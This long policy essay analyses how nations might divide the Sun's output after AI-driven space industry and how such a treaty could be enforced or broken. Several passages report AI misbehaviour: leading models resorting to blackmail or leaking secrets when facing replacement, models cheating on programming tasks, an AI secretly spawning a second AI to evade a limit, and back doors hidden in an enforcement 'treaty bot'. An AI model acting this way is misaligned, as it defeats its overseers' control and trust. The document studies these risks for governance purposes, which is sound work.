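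Rivals with their own industry in space would change the result. If everyone's industry doubled every year and the leader started one year before the rest, any two followers together would match it. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* predicts that rivals with the same technology would start almost together, and in that case no single country could refuse. A difference in growth rates would be more dangerous. If the leader's industry doubled every ten months and the others' every twelve, then after 20 years it would be 16 times as large as that of a rival that started on the same day.

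Even a leader that could refuse might prefer to renew the agreement. Under square-root values, a party with a guaranteed 40 percent would prefer a contest only if it thought its chance of taking everything was above 63 percent. Under Moorhouse's logarithmic values, the threshold is about 90 percent. A leader only twice as large as its nearest rival would probably renew.

The countries that share the last 20 percent are in the weakest position. Most of them would have nothing in space by year 20. The United States and China could let the agreement lapse and sign a new one that gave them half each, without breaking any promise. Kenya would then lose its share 37 years before the large powers filled theirs. A permanent division would at least leave Kenya with a legal right when sunlight became scarce, but it would also preserve any mistakes in the treaty about digital minds or people not yet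 born.

### Fixing some terms and leaving others open

Governments could make a small minimum permanent, such as the light that reaches the Earth and a millionth of an equal share for every person, and leave the agreement's other terms open to revision. The minimum would take almost nothing from the large powers, so they would have little to gain from attacking it, and it would do little harm if it turned out to be a mistake.

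For the rest, the date of revision could depend on growth. A clause that reopened the shares whenever industry in space had grown a thousandfold would take effect about every ten years if industry doubled annually, and about every 50 if it doubled every five years. The clause would adapt to a pace that nobody can predict, though the parties would need honest growth figures. They could also stagger the renewals by reopening a twentieth of the claims each year. No single date would then decide everything, and a party preparing to leave the agreement would have to reveal its plan while its advantage was still small.

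A reader in the *AI 2040 Plan A* discussion suggests a global rule against permanent commitments by people who do not understand what they are giving up. The rule could stop a claim holder from permanently binding her descendants, or from having an AI lock in her own beliefs so that she never reconsidered them. However, someone would have to judge whether she understood what she was giving up.

The rule for who votes on revisions is the hardest term to leave open. Forethought points out that most democracies still elect politicians by plurality vote, although researchers have known of better methods for decades, because the people who would have to adopt a new method would lose power under it. Similarly, if the first treaty gave votes in proportion to economic output, the largest economies could block any later move to votes by population, as could small states if each state had one vote.

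## Whether the first to industrialize would keep the agreement

A country that became strong enough could ignore the treaty. Suppose two powers of roughly equal strength agree to take half of the Sun's output each, and 30 years later one of them owns nearly all the industry in space. The agreement then requires it to leave half the sunlight to a party that cannot stop it from taking everything. Both sides can foresee this when they sign, so the promise may be worth little from the start.

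*Law-Following AI 3*, a post on keeping promises made before AGI, lists space colonization as one subject of such promises. It compares them to the security assurances that Russia gave Ukraine in return for surrendering its Soviet nuclear weapons, and later violated.

Political scientists call this a commitment problem. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) describes a party that is strong now but expects to weaken. The party will accept a deal only if it offers at least as much as the party could get by using its power today. Its rival can promise that much, but if power shifts far and fast enough, the rival is "certain to want to renege". The first party therefore uses its power before it weakens.

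Suppose the prize is worth 100, a contest would destroy a tenth of it, and the odds today are even. Each side can expect 45 from a contest now. If one side's chance of winning later rises to 95 percent, it could then expect 0.95 × 90 = 85.5 from a contest, so it will leave the other at most 14.5. A promise of 50 is therefore worth at most 14.5 to the side that expects to fall behind, which does better by contesting the prize now. The future leader could make up the difference by giving the other side 30.5 in advance, but it has no sunlight to hand over yet, so it would have to offer chips, money or restraint in AI.

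The future leader also loses if it can't make a credible promise. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that both states would like the rising one to give the declining one a guarantee, but both know that the guarantee will be worthless later. Powell finds the same problem when states bargain over something that affects their future bargaining power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. Sunlight is an extreme case because each solar collector helps its owner build more.

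The objection does not apply if several rivals industrialize space at nearly the same time and none pulls far ahead.

### Whether any claim would survive superintelligence

Some sceptics think it hardly matters who signs, because human property rights are unlikely to survive the arrival of superintelligence. On their view, a property right is an entry in a government database that holds only while somebody with enough force defends it. The Spanish took the Aztecs' gold because they had better weapons. A superintelligence that respected legal forms could still persuade people to sign their shares away. Many AIs might recognize one another's property, as states recognize borders, but not recognize humans' property. Even an AI that cared about everyone would have no obvious reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it was built.

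Some people think legal claims might survive, though they agree that nobody would keep anything if AI turned against its makers. They think AI might keep following its specification, the document in which a developer sets out how its AI should behave. Current specifications resemble instructions to a good remote worker: serve the users, obey national law, avoid scandals and defer to the company's board. If AI goes quickly from remote worker to superintelligence, there may be little time to replace these instructions. The politicians and executives in charge would also mostly be wealthy people with a stake in the existing order, so money and legal claims could survive.

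The sceptics reply that models still cheat on programming tasks, so they have not absorbed even today's rules. They also doubt that rules for chatbots would restrain an AI capable of taking over. They add that a chief executive might change the specification in several steps that each looked harmless. The defenders answer that the executive would need a team of very competent engineers to stay silent for months, and such teams have tended to quit, criticize their employers and found competitors.

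If this defence works, it works best for claims within one country. An AI that obeys American law would protect an American's shares in a mining company. But it would protect China's claim to 40 percent of the Sun only if American law recognized that claim, and Congress can pass a law that contradicts a treaty. AI that followed national law might therefore help the first industrializer break the agreement.

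### What might hold a dominant country back

The leader might keep its promise because it would give up little by doing so. Suppose an attempt to take everything either succeeds or leaves the leader with nothing. The table shows how large the risk of failure must be for the leader to prefer keeping its promise.

| Share promised to others | Value in proportion | Square root | Moorhouse's logarithm |
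|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 50 percent | 29 percent | 8 percent |
| 20 percent | 20 percent | 11 percent | 2 percent |
| 1 percent | 1 percent | 0.5 percent | 0.1 percent |

If a dominant country valued resources by their square root, it would probably break a promise to give away half of them, because it would rarely face the 29 percent risk needed to make keeping the promise worthwhile. But it might well keep a promise to give away 1 percent, because even a very strong country can't rule out a one in 200 chance that breaking it would go badly wrong. Divided among nine billion people, 1 percent of the Sun's output would give each of them about 25 times the energy the whole world uses now. Small promises are therefore much more believable than promises of equal shares, although they would leave everyone else at the leader's mercy. If the leader faced no risk, even a small promise would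 depend on its goodwill.

Domestic law and public opinion could also restrain the first to industrialize, but they have not always stopped a determined government. In 1832 the US Supreme Court upheld the Cherokees' treaty rights against the state of Georgia, but the federal government expelled them a few years later.

Governments have at least needed people to carry out orders to break an agreement. *Treaty-Following AI*, a law article, explains why AI agents that are loyal to a government but indifferent to the law would make breaches easier. Soldiers and officials may object on moral grounds, tell the press, or fear prosecution, foreign sanctions and the end of their careers. AI agents might do none of these things. The article also cites experiments in which machines complied with people's requests to cheat much more than other people did.

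Voters could lose their influence for a similar reason. Forethought warns that even democratic countries could well become autocratic once they no longer need human labour for their economies or armies. Rodriguez's *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027* quotes Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, as saying that whoever controls all the AIs "does not need humans". With one to five companies running a few leading models each, he expects about ten AI minds to decide almost everything. Public opinion would then restrain the leader only if somebody had built those AIs to respect it.

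A leader might also keep its word so that others will trust it in future. This motive lasts as long as the others have something the leader wants. Once its lunar industry makes its own chips, the leader might still want allies, foreign research or freedom from sabotage, but these are worth little compared with half of the Sun's output.

### The fear of being next

In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi gives a reason for the strong not to seize property even from owners who cannot defend it. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI companies. He asks why the other 49 American states do not confiscate Alaska's roughly $1 trillion of private and state wealth, since they could amend the constitution to make it legal and would easily win a war. He answers that every other owner would then fear being next, so people would stop investing and working,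 and there would be little left to buy with the seized wealth.

In AXRP's interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi's main historical example of the economic damage from confiscation is Soviet Russia, where the Bolsheviks nationalized industry and requisitioned crops between 1918 and 1921. He says industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent. War was also ravaging the country, so confiscation does not explain the whole collapse.

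Assadi applies the argument to AIs. If they can own property and earn wages, they will want to preserve the legal system that protects their savings, and that system also protects humans. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objects that productive AIs could agree to expropriate only those who produce nothing. Assadi replies that those AIs will become obsolete when better ones arrive and will then live off their property as humans do, so a rule allowing the unproductive to be expropriated would eventually apply to them. His reply assumes that AI keeps improving and that old AIs cannot upgrade themselves.

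The same fear could restrain the first to industrialize if it were a group of many owners. Suppose an American coalition of mining companies, pension funds and AI firms controlled most of the industry in space. If the coalition voided Kenya's share, a small fund in it might fear that its partners would eventually void its own share too. But owners may believe that only foreigners' shares are at risk. During the First World War, the US government seized the American assets of the German company Bayer and auctioned them off, and Americans went on investing.

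Assadi accepts that his argument fails if a single agent can dominate everyone, because there would be no other owners left to frighten. He thinks this is unlikely, and puts the chance of an intelligence explosion driven by software alone at 5 to 10 percent. But dividing the Sun early is meant largely for cases in which one party does get far ahead.

Assadi's reading of history supports the same conclusion. In response to the example of the Aztecs, he notes that even the conquistadors did not take all the property of the peoples they conquered. He thinks expelling the Cherokees also harmed the United States considerably, because other tribes stopped taking its offers seriously and the Indian Wars grew worse. The United States nevertheless kept the land. Assadi considers Tasmania the most plausible case in which total expropriation served the conquerors' interests, because the colonists were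 vastly stronger and found no authorities to negotiate with. He expects AIs to be most dangerous to human property if a very powerful and clearly separate society of them appears suddenly. A country whose industry had grown a thousandfold in ten years would put its neighbours in a similar position.

### When trust stops paying

The argument about reputation is a repeated game, in which the same parties meet again and again and can punish a cheat by refusing to deal with it later. Let T be what the leader gains each year from being trusted, r the annual rate at which it discounts the future, and G its one-time gain from grabbing the others' share. If the benefits of trust start next year and never end, they are worth T/r today. The leader keeps the agreement as long as

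T / r > G

If trust is worth 10 a year to the leader, and the leader discounts the future at 5 percent, then trust has a present value of 200. The leader would not be tempted to break the agreement to seize resources worth 50.

| Situation | Value of trust | Value of grabbing | Leader's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing grows | 200 | 50 | Keep the agreement |
| The prize has doubled three times | 200 | 400 | Break it |
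| Others now matter a tenth as much | 20 | 50 | Break it |
| The prize pays 15 a year for ever | 200 | 300 | Break it |
| The same prize, with a 1 percent discount rate | 1,000 | 1,500 | Break it |

If the prize grows but the value of trust does not, the leader eventually has a reason to cheat. If the prize doubles every year, the leader breaks even by cheating after two years and gains after three. Making trust a hundred times as valuable would delay this by less than seven years. If the prize doubled only every 20 years, the leader would have no reason to cheat for 40 years, and trade would probably have grown by then too. Cooperation would also survive fast growth if the benefits of trust doubled along with the prize, as they might if several powers were industrializing space together and trading.

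Compliance in the early years would be weak evidence that the leader intended to keep the agreement. A leader that expects what it could seize to double every year gains more by waiting than by seizing it now, so one that planned to cheat would comply until it could cheat safely.

Patience does not make the leader less likely to cheat if the gain from cheating is permanent. In most repeated games, players who care more about the future cheat less, because they have more to lose from a bad reputation. But if seizing resources benefits the leader every year forever, the discount rate affects the value of the resources and the value of being trusted equally. The leader then cheats whenever the resources are worth more per year than trust, however patient it is.

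Experiments support the ordinary version of the theory. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó had people play prisoner's dilemma games, in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. After each round, the game continued or ended at random. The prospect of further rounds made players cheat much less, closely matching the theory's predictions. But players in such experiments cannot use their winnings from one round to permanently exclude the others.

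In *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996) model rivals who fight over resources across time. They find that cooperation can get worse when the rivals value the future more. They also find that conflict wastes more when resources can grow faster, when the rivals start with more resources, and when fighting is more effective. An industrial explosion would increase at least the growth rate and the starting resources.

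Salib and Goldstein (2026) similarly argue that, under present law, humans and AIs are likely to face a prisoner's dilemma in which each does best by permanently disempowering or destroying the other, even if that means great losses. They propose giving AIs the right to make contracts and hold property. According to Assadi, this proposal assumes that AIs will still want to hire humans, for example to maintain data centres. A space treaty likewise needs a leader that still wants something from the other signatories.

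The agreement is even harder to sustain if both sides can predict when the leader will overtake everyone else combined. If they know this will happen in year 23, the follower has a reason to strike in year 22, which gives the leader a reason to act in year 21, and so on back towards the signing. Uncertainty about the date weakens this reasoning but leaves both sides nervous.

### AI that refuses to break the treaty

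If other states cannot trust the future leader to want to keep its promise, the leader might build AI agents that would refuse to help break it. O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents in important settings such as government should obey the people or organizations they work for but refuse illegal orders. *Treaty-Following AI* extends this idea to agreements between states. A government's AI agents would follow its instructions except where doing so would violate a designated treaty. The article suggests that states could use such agents to make nearly irrevocable promises to share the benefits of AI. These promises are meant to reassure lagging states, which might otherwise fear that the leader would break its word as its lead grew.

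Under an agreement on space, both powers would install such agents in their mines, factories and rockets while the two powers were still equally strong. If the leader later ordered its agents to take more than its share of sunlight, they would refuse. The leader would have to replace all of them before it could cheat, and the other signatories might notice in time.

*Law-Following AI 3* considers a smaller example, in which two companies agree to split their profits from AGI. One fears that the other's AI will secretly create a second AI, which earns money outside the company and pays the company's shareholders directly. A space company's AI could evade a limit on collectors in the same way, by setting up a factory that nobody officially owns. The post therefore proposes that every sufficiently advanced AI that either side trains, uses or benefits from should have to obey the law and treat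 itself as bound by the agreement. Where the wording is ambiguous, the stricter reading would apply. Neither side would be allowed to use AI in a dispute unless the other had equal access to it, since the side with the better AI lawyer might otherwise win every case.

Relying on AI to keep the agreement demands a lot of alignment, the work of making AI reliably pursue the aims its designers intend. The AI must refuse its own government's orders to break the agreement, even when the government invents a good excuse, and its successors must do the same. A leader might need 57 years to make full use of a 40 percent share of the Sun. If each year's new generation of AI had a 1 percent chance of losing the commitment, the chance of losing it at some point in those years would be about 44 percent. Current models are not reliable enough. *Treaty-Following AI* describes tests in which leading models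 resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets when they faced replacement or a change of goals, often despite direct orders not to.

Inspectors would have to check the AI's training and then confirm that the approved version is the one running the factories. *Law-Following AI 3* would give this job to a neutral third party bound to secrecy, so that neither side could use inspections for spying. Inspectors could in principle read an AI's training records and examine every artificial neuron, which is a closer look than they could get at a human official. They still can't tell from the neurons what a model will do in 30 years. They would also have to rule out a secret, lawless AI, which could be harder than examining the ones they know about.

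*Treaty-Following AI* concentrates on agents that states deploy and leaves private companies' agents for later. A treaty on space could not leave them out, because one private company launches most of the mass that reaches orbit. The parties would have to make every launch licence conditional on the company's AIs obeying the treaty.

Rivals could also jointly build a single AI to enforce the agreement. Assadi calls such an AI a "treaty bot" and warns that one party might hide a back door in it, and that a less sophisticated party might not be able to inspect it. For example, China might be able to find an American back door itself, while Kenya would have to rely on another party's engineers.

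In Forethought's plan for AI guards on interstellar probes, each guard would have to be able to overpower everyone in its colony, watch for industrial build-up, and prevent any new superintelligence from interfering with it. An enforcer inside the solar system would need similar powers over the leader's factories. If all copies were identical, one bug could disable or corrupt them all. Using ten different designs would avoid that, but if each had an independent 1 percent chance of a serious flaw, the chance that at least one was flawed would be nearly 10 percent. Forethought would probably oppose such an enforcer without strong guarantees that it would enforce only its narrow code.

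### Hostages and shared factories

Each side could instead hold something the other would not want to lose. *AI 2040* applies this idea to computing power. Under what it calls "mutually assured compute destruction", China keeps data centres in Canada and the United States keeps some in Mongolia. Each country can destroy the other's data centres, but would lose its own if it did.

Friedman objects that such hostages may invite the attack they are meant to prevent. Submarines with nuclear missiles can survive a first strike, so their owner can wait before responding. Rivals may be tempted to seize or sabotage a vulnerable data centre, and a false alarm could lead to its rapid destruction. A LessWrong critique of *AI 2040* adds that one side might depend on computing power more than the other. If China needed its chips less than the United States did, it could gain by destroying both countries'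 chips. Radar can also detect missiles in flight, whereas experts might disagree for months about whether an AI programme had become dangerous. A factory spreading across the Moon would be easier to see, but the parties would still need a procedure for settling disputes before anyone destroyed anything.

Hostages on Earth also deter less as industry in space grows. In the example where trust is worth 200 and the prize doubles every year, a hostage worth another 1,400 would delay the leader's temptation by only three years. The hostage would have to grow as fast as the prize. The parties could arrange this by building into every new factory in space a switch that lets the other side shut it down. Inspectors would have to check every factory's switch and look for factories without one. The AI running the factories would have to leave the switches alone and build one into each new factory, even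 if its owner told it not to. An AI that reliable could probably follow the treaty without a switch, but the switch would give some protection if the AI turned out to be less obedient to the treaty than its designers believed.

Joint ownership would make the leader's industry partly the other side's property. A stake in an AGI company under Bostrom's open investment model gives its owner a reason to want the company to succeed, but no means of stopping it from breaking a treaty or cancelling the stake. To protect its share, the other side would need joint control. For instance, no factory could copy itself unless both governments entered a key, and engineers from both would inspect the machinery. The AI would have to ignore any order that came from only one government. Both governments would also have to keep other self-copying machines out of space, or the leader could build a second industry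 that it controlled alone.

Joint control would do little to protect countries without a key. A commenter on the LessWrong critique warns that those who hold world-changing power can negotiate among themselves to cut everyone else out. If the United States and China held the only two keys, they could agree to take Kenya's share.

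## Detecting and stopping a breach

Suppose an agreement gives each of two large powers 40 percent of the Sun's output and leaves 20 percent for everyone else, and one of the two starts taking more than its share. The others have to notice, agree that it is a breach, and act while they still can.

A breach could come early or late. An early one might be a self-copying factory that a government builds on the Moon during a moratorium. It would be small enough to stop, but it could also go unnoticed. A late breach would be obvious. If a power reached its limit of 40 percent of the sunlight and its industry kept doubling every year, it would be using 60 percent seven months later. If the other large power was already using its own 40 percent, none would be left for the rest of the world.

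### Launches and payloads

Rocket launches are hard to hide. Missile-warning satellites pick up the heat of any large rocket, and its size limits how much it can carry. So few rockets go to the Moon that each one stands out. In *Salmon Swimming Upstream*, a report for the think tank CSIS, Swope and Gleason (2024) count about 20 lunar missions between 2014 and 2024, a period in which people launched more than 12,000 objects into space.

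Observers can estimate the mass of a rocket's cargo but can't tell what the cargo is. Inspectors at the launch site could look for machines that copy themselves, or for parts that a lunar factory cannot yet make, such as chips. But governments would probably refuse to let them open military payloads, and a robot that repairs satellites may look much like one that builds factories.

Counting the tonnes launched works well while the industry in space needs parts from Earth. A million-tonne industry that makes 95 percent of its own mass has to import 50,000 tonnes to double in size, about 21 times what SpaceX carried to orbit in 2025. No country could hide that many flights. If the industry needed only a thousandth of its mass from Earth, it could double with 1,000 tonnes of imports, and the flights might pass for ordinary supply missions.

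Inspectors could also visit the factory. Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty opens stations and equipment on the Moon and other celestial bodies to representatives of other states, on a reciprocal basis and with reasonable notice. But few states could get there, and the article does not cover collectors orbiting the Sun, because they are not on a celestial body.

### The blind spot around the Moon

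Surveillance is good near the Earth but poor beyond geosynchronous orbit, which is about 36,000 kilometres up and holds many communications satellites. The region from there to somewhat past the Moon, called cislunar space, has 1,728 times the volume inside geosynchronous orbit, according to Albon (2026) in *AFRL Plans to Award $30M for Cislunar Operations Project*. She quotes Major General Stephen Purdy of the US Space Force, who told a conference in October that "we really don't see what's going on in that arena."

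Spacecraft near the Moon are hard to track mainly because they are so far away. Ground radar tracks satellites in low orbits, but an echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so an object near the Moon returns a signal more than 10,000 times fainter than the same object would in geosynchronous orbit. Swope and Gleason think the power needed probably rules out radar at that distance. Radio receivers can track a spacecraft as far away as the Moon, but only if it transmits. The standard equations for predicting satellite positions also quickly become inaccurate near the Moon because they leave out its gravity.

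Amato and Lee (2026), in *Concurrent Space-Based Observer Placement and Scheduling for Cislunar Space Domain Awareness*, call ground-based telescopes ineffective for monitoring the space between Earth and the Moon, and work out where to put telescopes in space instead. The number needed depends partly on how far each can see. By their brightness formula, a telescope with the sensitivity they assume could see a fairly dark sphere two metres wide from at most about 81,000 kilometres away, a fifth of the distance to the Moon, or 46,000 kilometres if the sphere were only half lit. Each telescope also has to stop observing at times to recharge its batteries or send data to Earth.

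Better image processing can help ground telescopes detect fainter spacecraft. In *Quadratic shift-and-stack for Ground-Based Optical Detection of Faint Cislunar Objects*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) combined many short exposures of Tiandu-1, a Chinese spacecraft, shifting each image to follow its motion. The usual method assumes steady motion, so its results got worse after 29 minutes as the craft's path curved. When they allowed for acceleration, the signal-to-noise ratio kept improving for the full 46 minutes and ended 31 percent higher than the older method's best. In simulations, the new method revealed objects up to two and a half times fainter. Searching for an unannounced spacecraft would be harder because the software would have to try many possible speeds and accelerations.

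No telescope on Earth can see the far side of the Moon. A craft in low lunar orbit is hidden only briefly, because it circles the Moon in as little as two hours, but a factory on the far side would always be hidden. Seeing it would take a satellite in lunar orbit. Such a satellite could easily photograph the solar panels needed to generate one gigawatt, which would cover nearly four square kilometres at 20 percent efficiency.

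The United States has begun to work on the problem. An Air Force Research Laboratory project has $30 million for 15 small contracts on surveillance, communications and navigation. A prototype tracking satellite should launch in mid-2027, according to Aviation Week's *AFRL Cislunar Space Tracking Prototype Due To Launch In Mid-’27*. Wilkins (2026) reports in *US Space Force Declares Far Side of the Moon a "Warfighting Domain"* that the military is also considering at least five reconnaissance craft to counter China's lunar programme.

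These would be one side's military satellites, so the other side might not trust their data. Novelly (2026), in *U.S. officials*, quotes Richard Palmer of US Space Command as saying the United States is "not there to warmonger" and wants its work to set norms of behaviour near the Moon. Chinese officials could say the same about their own satellites. A civilian network with open data would be easier to trust. *Small-Body Science with the Nautilus Space Observatory* (2026) proposes five to eight wide-field telescopes, each about half a metre across, to find natural objects as small as a metre in the Earth–Moon system. These telescopes should also be able to detect many spacecraft.

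### Heat from collectors

Farther out, larger industrial sites are easier to see. Amato and Lee's formula implies that an object two kilometres wide would be visible from 81 million kilometres away, more than half the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

Heat is harder to conceal than reflected light. Nearly all the power an industry uses ends up as heat, and in space almost the only way to shed heat is to radiate it as infrared light. A collector at Mercury's distance that absorbed all the sunlight falling on it and radiated from both sides would be at about 260 degrees Celsius. Its owner could beam the power elsewhere, but it would turn into heat wherever somebody used it. The owner could also point the radiators away from Earth, but this would stop hiding the heat as soon as another country put an infrared telescope elsewhere in the solar system.

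A one-gigawatt factory near the Earth's orbit would give off about as much heat as an asteroid one kilometre wide. The asteroid belt has more than a million asteroids at least that big, so a factory there might go unnoticed for a while, especially if it kept its radiators no warmer than sunlit rock. After ten doublings, it would use a thousand gigawatts and radiate as much heat as an asteroid 32 kilometres wide, and astronomers would notice a new object that bright.

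Other signs are less useful. *Self-replicating probes are imminent* suggests that machines copying themselves from asteroid material would leave unusual amounts of certain clays and other waste. The paper is about finding alien machines, but human ones should leave similar traces. Identifying these traces by telescope would require a close look, and by then the machines would already have processed a lot of rock.

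Dimming of the Sun would reveal a breach far too late. Sunlight varies by about 0.1% over the Sun's 11-year cycle, so an evenly spread swarm of solar collectors would stand out only once it caught roughly that share of the light. By then, an industry that began with one gigawatt would have doubled 48 times.

### Ways to resist

Parties can know about an activity and still disagree about whether it is a breach. Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to consult one another about activities that could cause "potentially harmful interference", but Swope and Gleason note that the treaty does not define the term or name anyone to settle disputes. A party accused of exceeding its share would dispute the measurements. An agreement on shares would need its own body to make the measurements and a deadline for that body's decisions.

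Refusing launch services is the mildest response. The US government could stop most American launches by grounding a single company, since SpaceX makes five of every six, according to CSET. Refusing launches would work against a small country or a private firm that depends on others' rockets, but not against the United States or China, which together made about 80 percent of the world's launches in 2023 and are the most likely to industrialize space first. If SpaceX or the US government broke the agreement, the other parties would have no launches to refuse them.

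Sanctions could deprive the breaching party of chips, customers and money on Earth. They would probably slow its growth rather than end it. If sanctions made its industry take twice as long to double in size, the other parties would have twice as long to find a better response.

In the Forethought podcast episode on US launch dominance, Parrack and Davidson discuss jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers and strikes on launch sites as ways rivals might fight back if the United States tried to keep them out of space. Other signatories could use the same methods against a party that broke an agreement.

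CSIS's *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* reports that Russia, Iran and others have used jamming and other electronic warfare at scale. Jamming works best on machines that need instructions or navigation signals. A factory run by its own AI needs few of either, so jamming would lose much of its effect as the factory became more independent.

A cyberattack could reach a distant factory within hours. The machines copy their software when they copy themselves, so a fault might spread to many of them. But an owner who expected an attack could cut the factory off from outside networks, and the attackers could not be sure of success until they tried.

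A ground-based laser may threaten a satellite 500 kilometres overhead, but the Moon is nearly 800 times as far away, so the same beam would be about 600,000 times weaker there. Strikes on launch sites would stop new supplies but would not affect what is already in space. They would be an act of war, possibly against a country with nuclear weapons. The UN Charter allows force only in self-defence or with the approval of the Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. If a company owned the sites, governments would also have to decide whether they were legitimate targets. CSIS says this question is already arising as commercial satellites play a larger part in wars.

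These responses are all strongest while the factory still depends on Earth. After that, the others would have to disable machines in space, and the machines could recover. If an attack destroyed 90 percent of an industry that doubled every year, it would regain its old size in three years and four months. Stopping it permanently would require repeated attacks or occupation of the sites.

### When the window closes

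Governments have sometimes reacted quickly. In October 1962, President Kennedy announced a naval blockade of Cuba eight days after an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites there. Enforcing a treaty has usually taken longer. An opposition group revealed Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, but the Security Council did not impose sanctions until December 2006, and Iran continued enriching uranium after that.

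Suppose the others can stop an industry only while it uses less than some amount of power S. If their response takes R years and the industry doubles every D years, they have to notice the breach before the industry reaches

S / 2^(R/D)

The table uses an assumed value of one terawatt for S. A solar-powered industry of that size on the Moon would need about 3,700 square kilometres of panels, and its owner could spread them over hundreds of sites. The true limit might be much higher or lower.

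| Time the response takes | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every year | Doubling every 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 days, as over Cuba | 970 gigawatts | 985 gigawatts | 997 gigawatts |
| 1 year | 250 gigawatts | 500 gigawatts | 870 gigawatts |
| 3 years | 16 gigawatts | 125 gigawatts | 660 gigawatts |
| 4 years 4 months, as over Iran | 2.5 gigawatts | 50 gigawatts | 550 gigawatts |

If the industry doubled every five years, even a response as slow as the one to Iran would leave time to act. If it doubled every six months, the others would have to notice the factory at 2.5 gigawatts, when it gave off no more heat than an asteroid less than two kilometres wide. Today's surveillance might miss it.

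Raising the limit tenfold, to ten terawatts, would give the others 3.3 more doublings, or about 20 months if each took six months. They could gain more time by deciding in advance what to do. An agreement could specify that launches and chip sales to a party stop automatically on the day the measuring body finds it in breach, with appeals afterwards. However, a mistaken measurement would then start a confrontation nobody had chosen.

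The calculation applies to early breaches. By the time a party exceeds a 40 percent share of the Sun, its industry is far beyond any limit of this kind, and only another power of similar size could do anything about it. That power might not have to attack, because it could claim the remaining free sunlight instead. This would halve what the breaching party could gain but would not help the countries entitled to that sunlight.

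### A nightwatchman on every probe

The supplement to *AI 2040* suggests AI guards for interstellar probes. These guards, called "nightwatchmen", would be in place before anyone could break the rules. Each would be a superintelligence that stops a colony from seizing resources that belong to others. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which only protects people and their property and enforces contracts. Forethought worked out the suggestion in more detail in August 2026.

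The proposal is about other stars and galaxies. If an aggressor conquered an inhabited galaxy, its neighbours might not learn of it for millions of years, and each would rather strengthen its own defences than fight a distant war. Forethought wants to prevent three kinds of harm that one colony could do to all the others or to its own inhabitants: wasting energy in a race to claim more territory, creating suffering on an enormous scale, and setting off a physical catastrophe such as vacuum decay. Vacuum decay is a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy all matter in its path. Binder, whom Forethought cites, thinks there is about a 25 percent chance that anyone could ever trigger it deliberately.

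The guard might have to monitor industry, new superintelligences and the use of computing power to stay stronger than everyone else in its colony. It could stop a probe from leaving if there was no copy of the guard on board or if the launch broke rules against racing. It could also stop anything the common code prohibited. Otherwise the colonists would govern themselves.

Guards could also take on two optional duties, enforcing contracts between distant partners who cannot check on each other and collecting taxes for public goods such as research. Without such enforcement, someone on Earth might spend resources for a partner in the Andromeda galaxy and find out two million years later that the partner never did the same.

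The rules could change after launch. If people voted for a new prohibition, or a scientist discovered a new way to cause a catastrophe, a legitimate authority would send an update to every guard. Forethought does not specify who would vote. An update would take about 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda, and the expansion of the universe will eventually put some settlements out of reach of any message. Forethought expects scientists to have discovered most of the dangers before the first probes leave, so guards would rarely need such updates.

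Forethought concedes that its plan has several drawbacks, including lock-in, since a code can be too hard to change as well as too easy. It argues that the plan may still come close to the minimum lock-in needed to avoid disaster, because the colonists would keep most of their freedom. It also wants people to settle the code only after long reflection.

Identical guards would be a single point of failure because they would share the same flaws. Even with only one guard for each of the 20 billion galaxies within reach, each guard would need a chance of failure well below one in 20 billion over its working life to make it likely that none would fail.

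The third drawback is surveillance, which some people would reject as incompatible with privacy or self-government even if it worked well. Forethought suggests strict monitoring for universal catastrophes and looser monitoring for matters such as unpaid taxes. The guards could also switch themselves off once the galaxies were too far apart to affect one another. That distance would contain vacuum decay but would not help people suffering inside a badly run galaxy.

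A guard would have to be on the first capable probe, since a guard sent later might never catch up or might arrive too weak to take control. Probes that are slow or cannot copy themselves would not need a guard, but nobody yet knows how capable a probe must be to need one.

### What distance changes

Within the solar system, news of a breach travels fast enough for others to punish it afterward. An industry that doubles every year grows by about 0.03 percent in the roughly four hours sunlight takes to reach Neptune. The same industry could grow 19-fold in the more than four years that news of a breach would take to arrive from the nearest star.

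Kevin Kohler notes that past empires held together despite communication delays of up to about three months, the time a ship took to sail from England to Australia in the nineteenth century. In three months, light travels about 500 times the distance to Neptune. By that standard, one government or treaty could cover all the planets, but not even the nearest star.

Spacecraft travel much more slowly than messages. Voyager 2 took 12 years to reach Neptune, and NASA's MESSENGER probe took six and a half years to enter orbit around Mercury, mainly because it had to lose so much speed. An industry that doubled every year would grow about 90-fold in six and a half years. Better rockets would shorten these trips, but parties that wanted to respond in time to a breach near Mercury would still have to station equipment there beforehand, and the agreement would have to let them.

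Once equipment is in place, stopping a breach depends on the relative strength of the parties. If the breaching power were twice as large as its nearest rival, the rival and a few allies could threaten enough damage to outweigh the gains from cheating. If it were a thousand times as large, they would know about the breach within hours but could do nothing about it. A nightwatchman solves this problem only if it is stronger than everyone it watches, and the large powers would have to accept that while they could still refuse.

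Countries with no industry in space would depend on other countries to defend their shares from the start. Kenya, for example, could ask the second-strongest power to treat any seizure of Kenya's sunlight as an attack on that power's own share. That power would have a reason to agree, since the stolen sunlight would strengthen its rival. But it would also have a reason to stay silent if the rival offered it half of Kenya's share.
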